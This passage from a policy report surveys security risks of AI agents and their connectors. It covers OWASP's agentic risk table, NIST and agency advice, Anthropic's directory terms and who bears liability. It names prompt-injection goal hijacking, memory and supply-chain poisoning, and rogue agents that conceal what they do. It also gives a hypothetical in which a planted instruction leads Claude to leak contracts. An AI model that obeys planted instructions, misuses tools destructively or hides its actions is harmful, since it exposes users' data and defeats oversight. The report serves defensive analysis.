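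The third source is OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces OWASP's list for agents and gives an incident for some entries.

| Risk | What happens | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
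| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials extend what the agent can do | None |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component the agent loads | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads to running code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted text affects later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure communication between agents | False messages misdirect other agents | None |
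| Cascading failures | An error spreads through connected systems | None |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation wins approval for a harmful action | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent acts on its own aims or conceals what it does | Replit |

### How strong is the evidence behind the advice?

The agencies and NIST agree that agents should have limited access, their own identities and detailed logs. Their advice on human approval is also compatible. The agencies recommend it repeatedly, but mainly for costly or irreversible actions, and NIST warns against overusing it. The small firm could follow both by requiring approval only when Claude changes a record.

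This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources aren't independent. The agencies direct readers to OWASP and NIST, and one of OWASP's expert reviewers works at NIST. Other reviewers came from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Zenity, which sells security for agents.

Most of the advice also rests on expert judgement. OWASP says more than 100 experts helped write its list, but that doesn't show how often each risk occurs. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the risks "not theoretical", yet they name incidents for only six of the ten and don't separate researchers' demonstrations from attacks on real victims. The agencies illustrate their guidance with invented scenarios. They admit that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible" because current tests are so limited.

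*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive comments on a separate NIST inquiry, including comments from companies. Many of the companies recommended the kind of product they sell. For example, Okta, which manages logins, wanted agents to have their own digital identities. Several argued that a model's resistance to attacks isn't enough and that there should also be a fixed control outside the model. Two research groups supported this view with attacks that beat defences more than 90% of the time. Attacks succeeded far less often against current Claude models in the tests described earlier, but the argument for an outside control doesn't depend on such a high success rate.

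Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands provides direct evidence for NIST's warning about approval fatigue. The advice to limit access follows from logic, since an attacker can't use a tool that the owner has blocked. Nobody has measured how much harm a company avoids by following the guidance as a whole.

### Who answers for the damage?

The agencies tell organisations to decide who is accountable before they deploy an agent. With an extension, the accountable party could be the assistant's vendor, the extension's developer, the marketplace's operator or the customer. For most Claude users, Anthropic is both the vendor and the marketplace's operator.

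Anthropic's directory terms put much of the burden on developers. Developers must accept reports of security flaws and investigate them with "a reasonable standard of care". They also agree to indemnify Anthropic against claims that arise from their software or from people's use of it. Anthropic may test or remove a listing at any time but accepts no duty to monitor it.

The indemnity protects Anthropic, not the customer, and nothing in these terms entitles the small firm to compensation if a connector loses the firm's data. The directory terms don't determine who ultimately bears the cost, because the firm has separate agreements with Anthropic and probably with the connector's operator. Novaknown concludes that whoever installed the extension bears it, which may often be true in practice.

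In Anthropic's view, customers choose what they install. It treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might add, leaves administrators to decide which to allow, and advises customers to try anything from outside its directory on fake data first. There is a good case for this, because only the customer knows which files are confidential and whether the job requires deleting any. Claude could also hardly do anything if Anthropic blocked every tool that someone could misuse.

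But a free choice is worth less when people can't judge what they are choosing. Users can't read a remote connector's code or stop it from changing, and in LayerX's calendar demonstration they could have vetted both extensions and still been exposed. Anthropic argued similarly when it designed Cowork, writing that if an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks, "admins should set a boundary that is absolute and always-on". A ten-person firm may have no administrator who could set one, and will probably keep the default settings.

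That is the best argument for safe defaults, which Novaknown's comparison with Microsoft's free malware scanning also supports. NIST makes the same point about consumers, saying that the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path". Current defaults are mixed:

- On Team and Enterprise plans, Claude can't exchange files with connectors until an owner allows it.
- Anthropic's *Personal connectors* says employees can use their own connectors in Slack channels in every organisation on the Team plan, with no setup by an administrator, though Claude asks the employee first.
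- OpenAI switches apps on by default for ChatGPT Business and off for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to PromptArmor.

OpenAI's choice seems backwards, since smaller customers are less likely to have someone who would notice a dangerous app and switch it off. Anthropic sets a better example with its rule that connectors in Claude's directory for finance, law, medicine and insurance must not allow irreversible or high-consequence actions without the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic could extend this rule to every connector, because a deleted customer record can be just as hard to recover in other businesses.

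Each party should probably be responsible for what it controls. If the small firm had set Gmail's sending tools to "Always allow" and a planted instruction led Claude to leak its contracts, the firm would share the blame with Anthropic, whose model followed the instruction. If the firm had blocked those tools and Claude sent the email anyway, the fault would be Anthropic's. The developer of the HubSpot connector would be responsible for a programming mistake in it.

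Establishing which of these happened requires good records. Two industry coalitions told NIST that logs should distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). Existing rules for reporting incidents don't help much. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the US government's definitions don't fit harm caused by an agent that was authorised to act.

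NIST's guidance is voluntary, but it may also matter in court. Wallsten and Lam expect a published NIST standard for agents to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and to be used in government contracts and insurance. Their forecast is about agents in general, and they don't address how a court would divide the blame over a connector. If they are right, a small firm could have to explain why it gave Claude more access than the job needed, and a vendor why the product came with that access switched on. Wallsten and Lam also warn that such a standard could favour whichever company's design NIST adopts. A trade group for app developers told NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones, which make many of the extensions.
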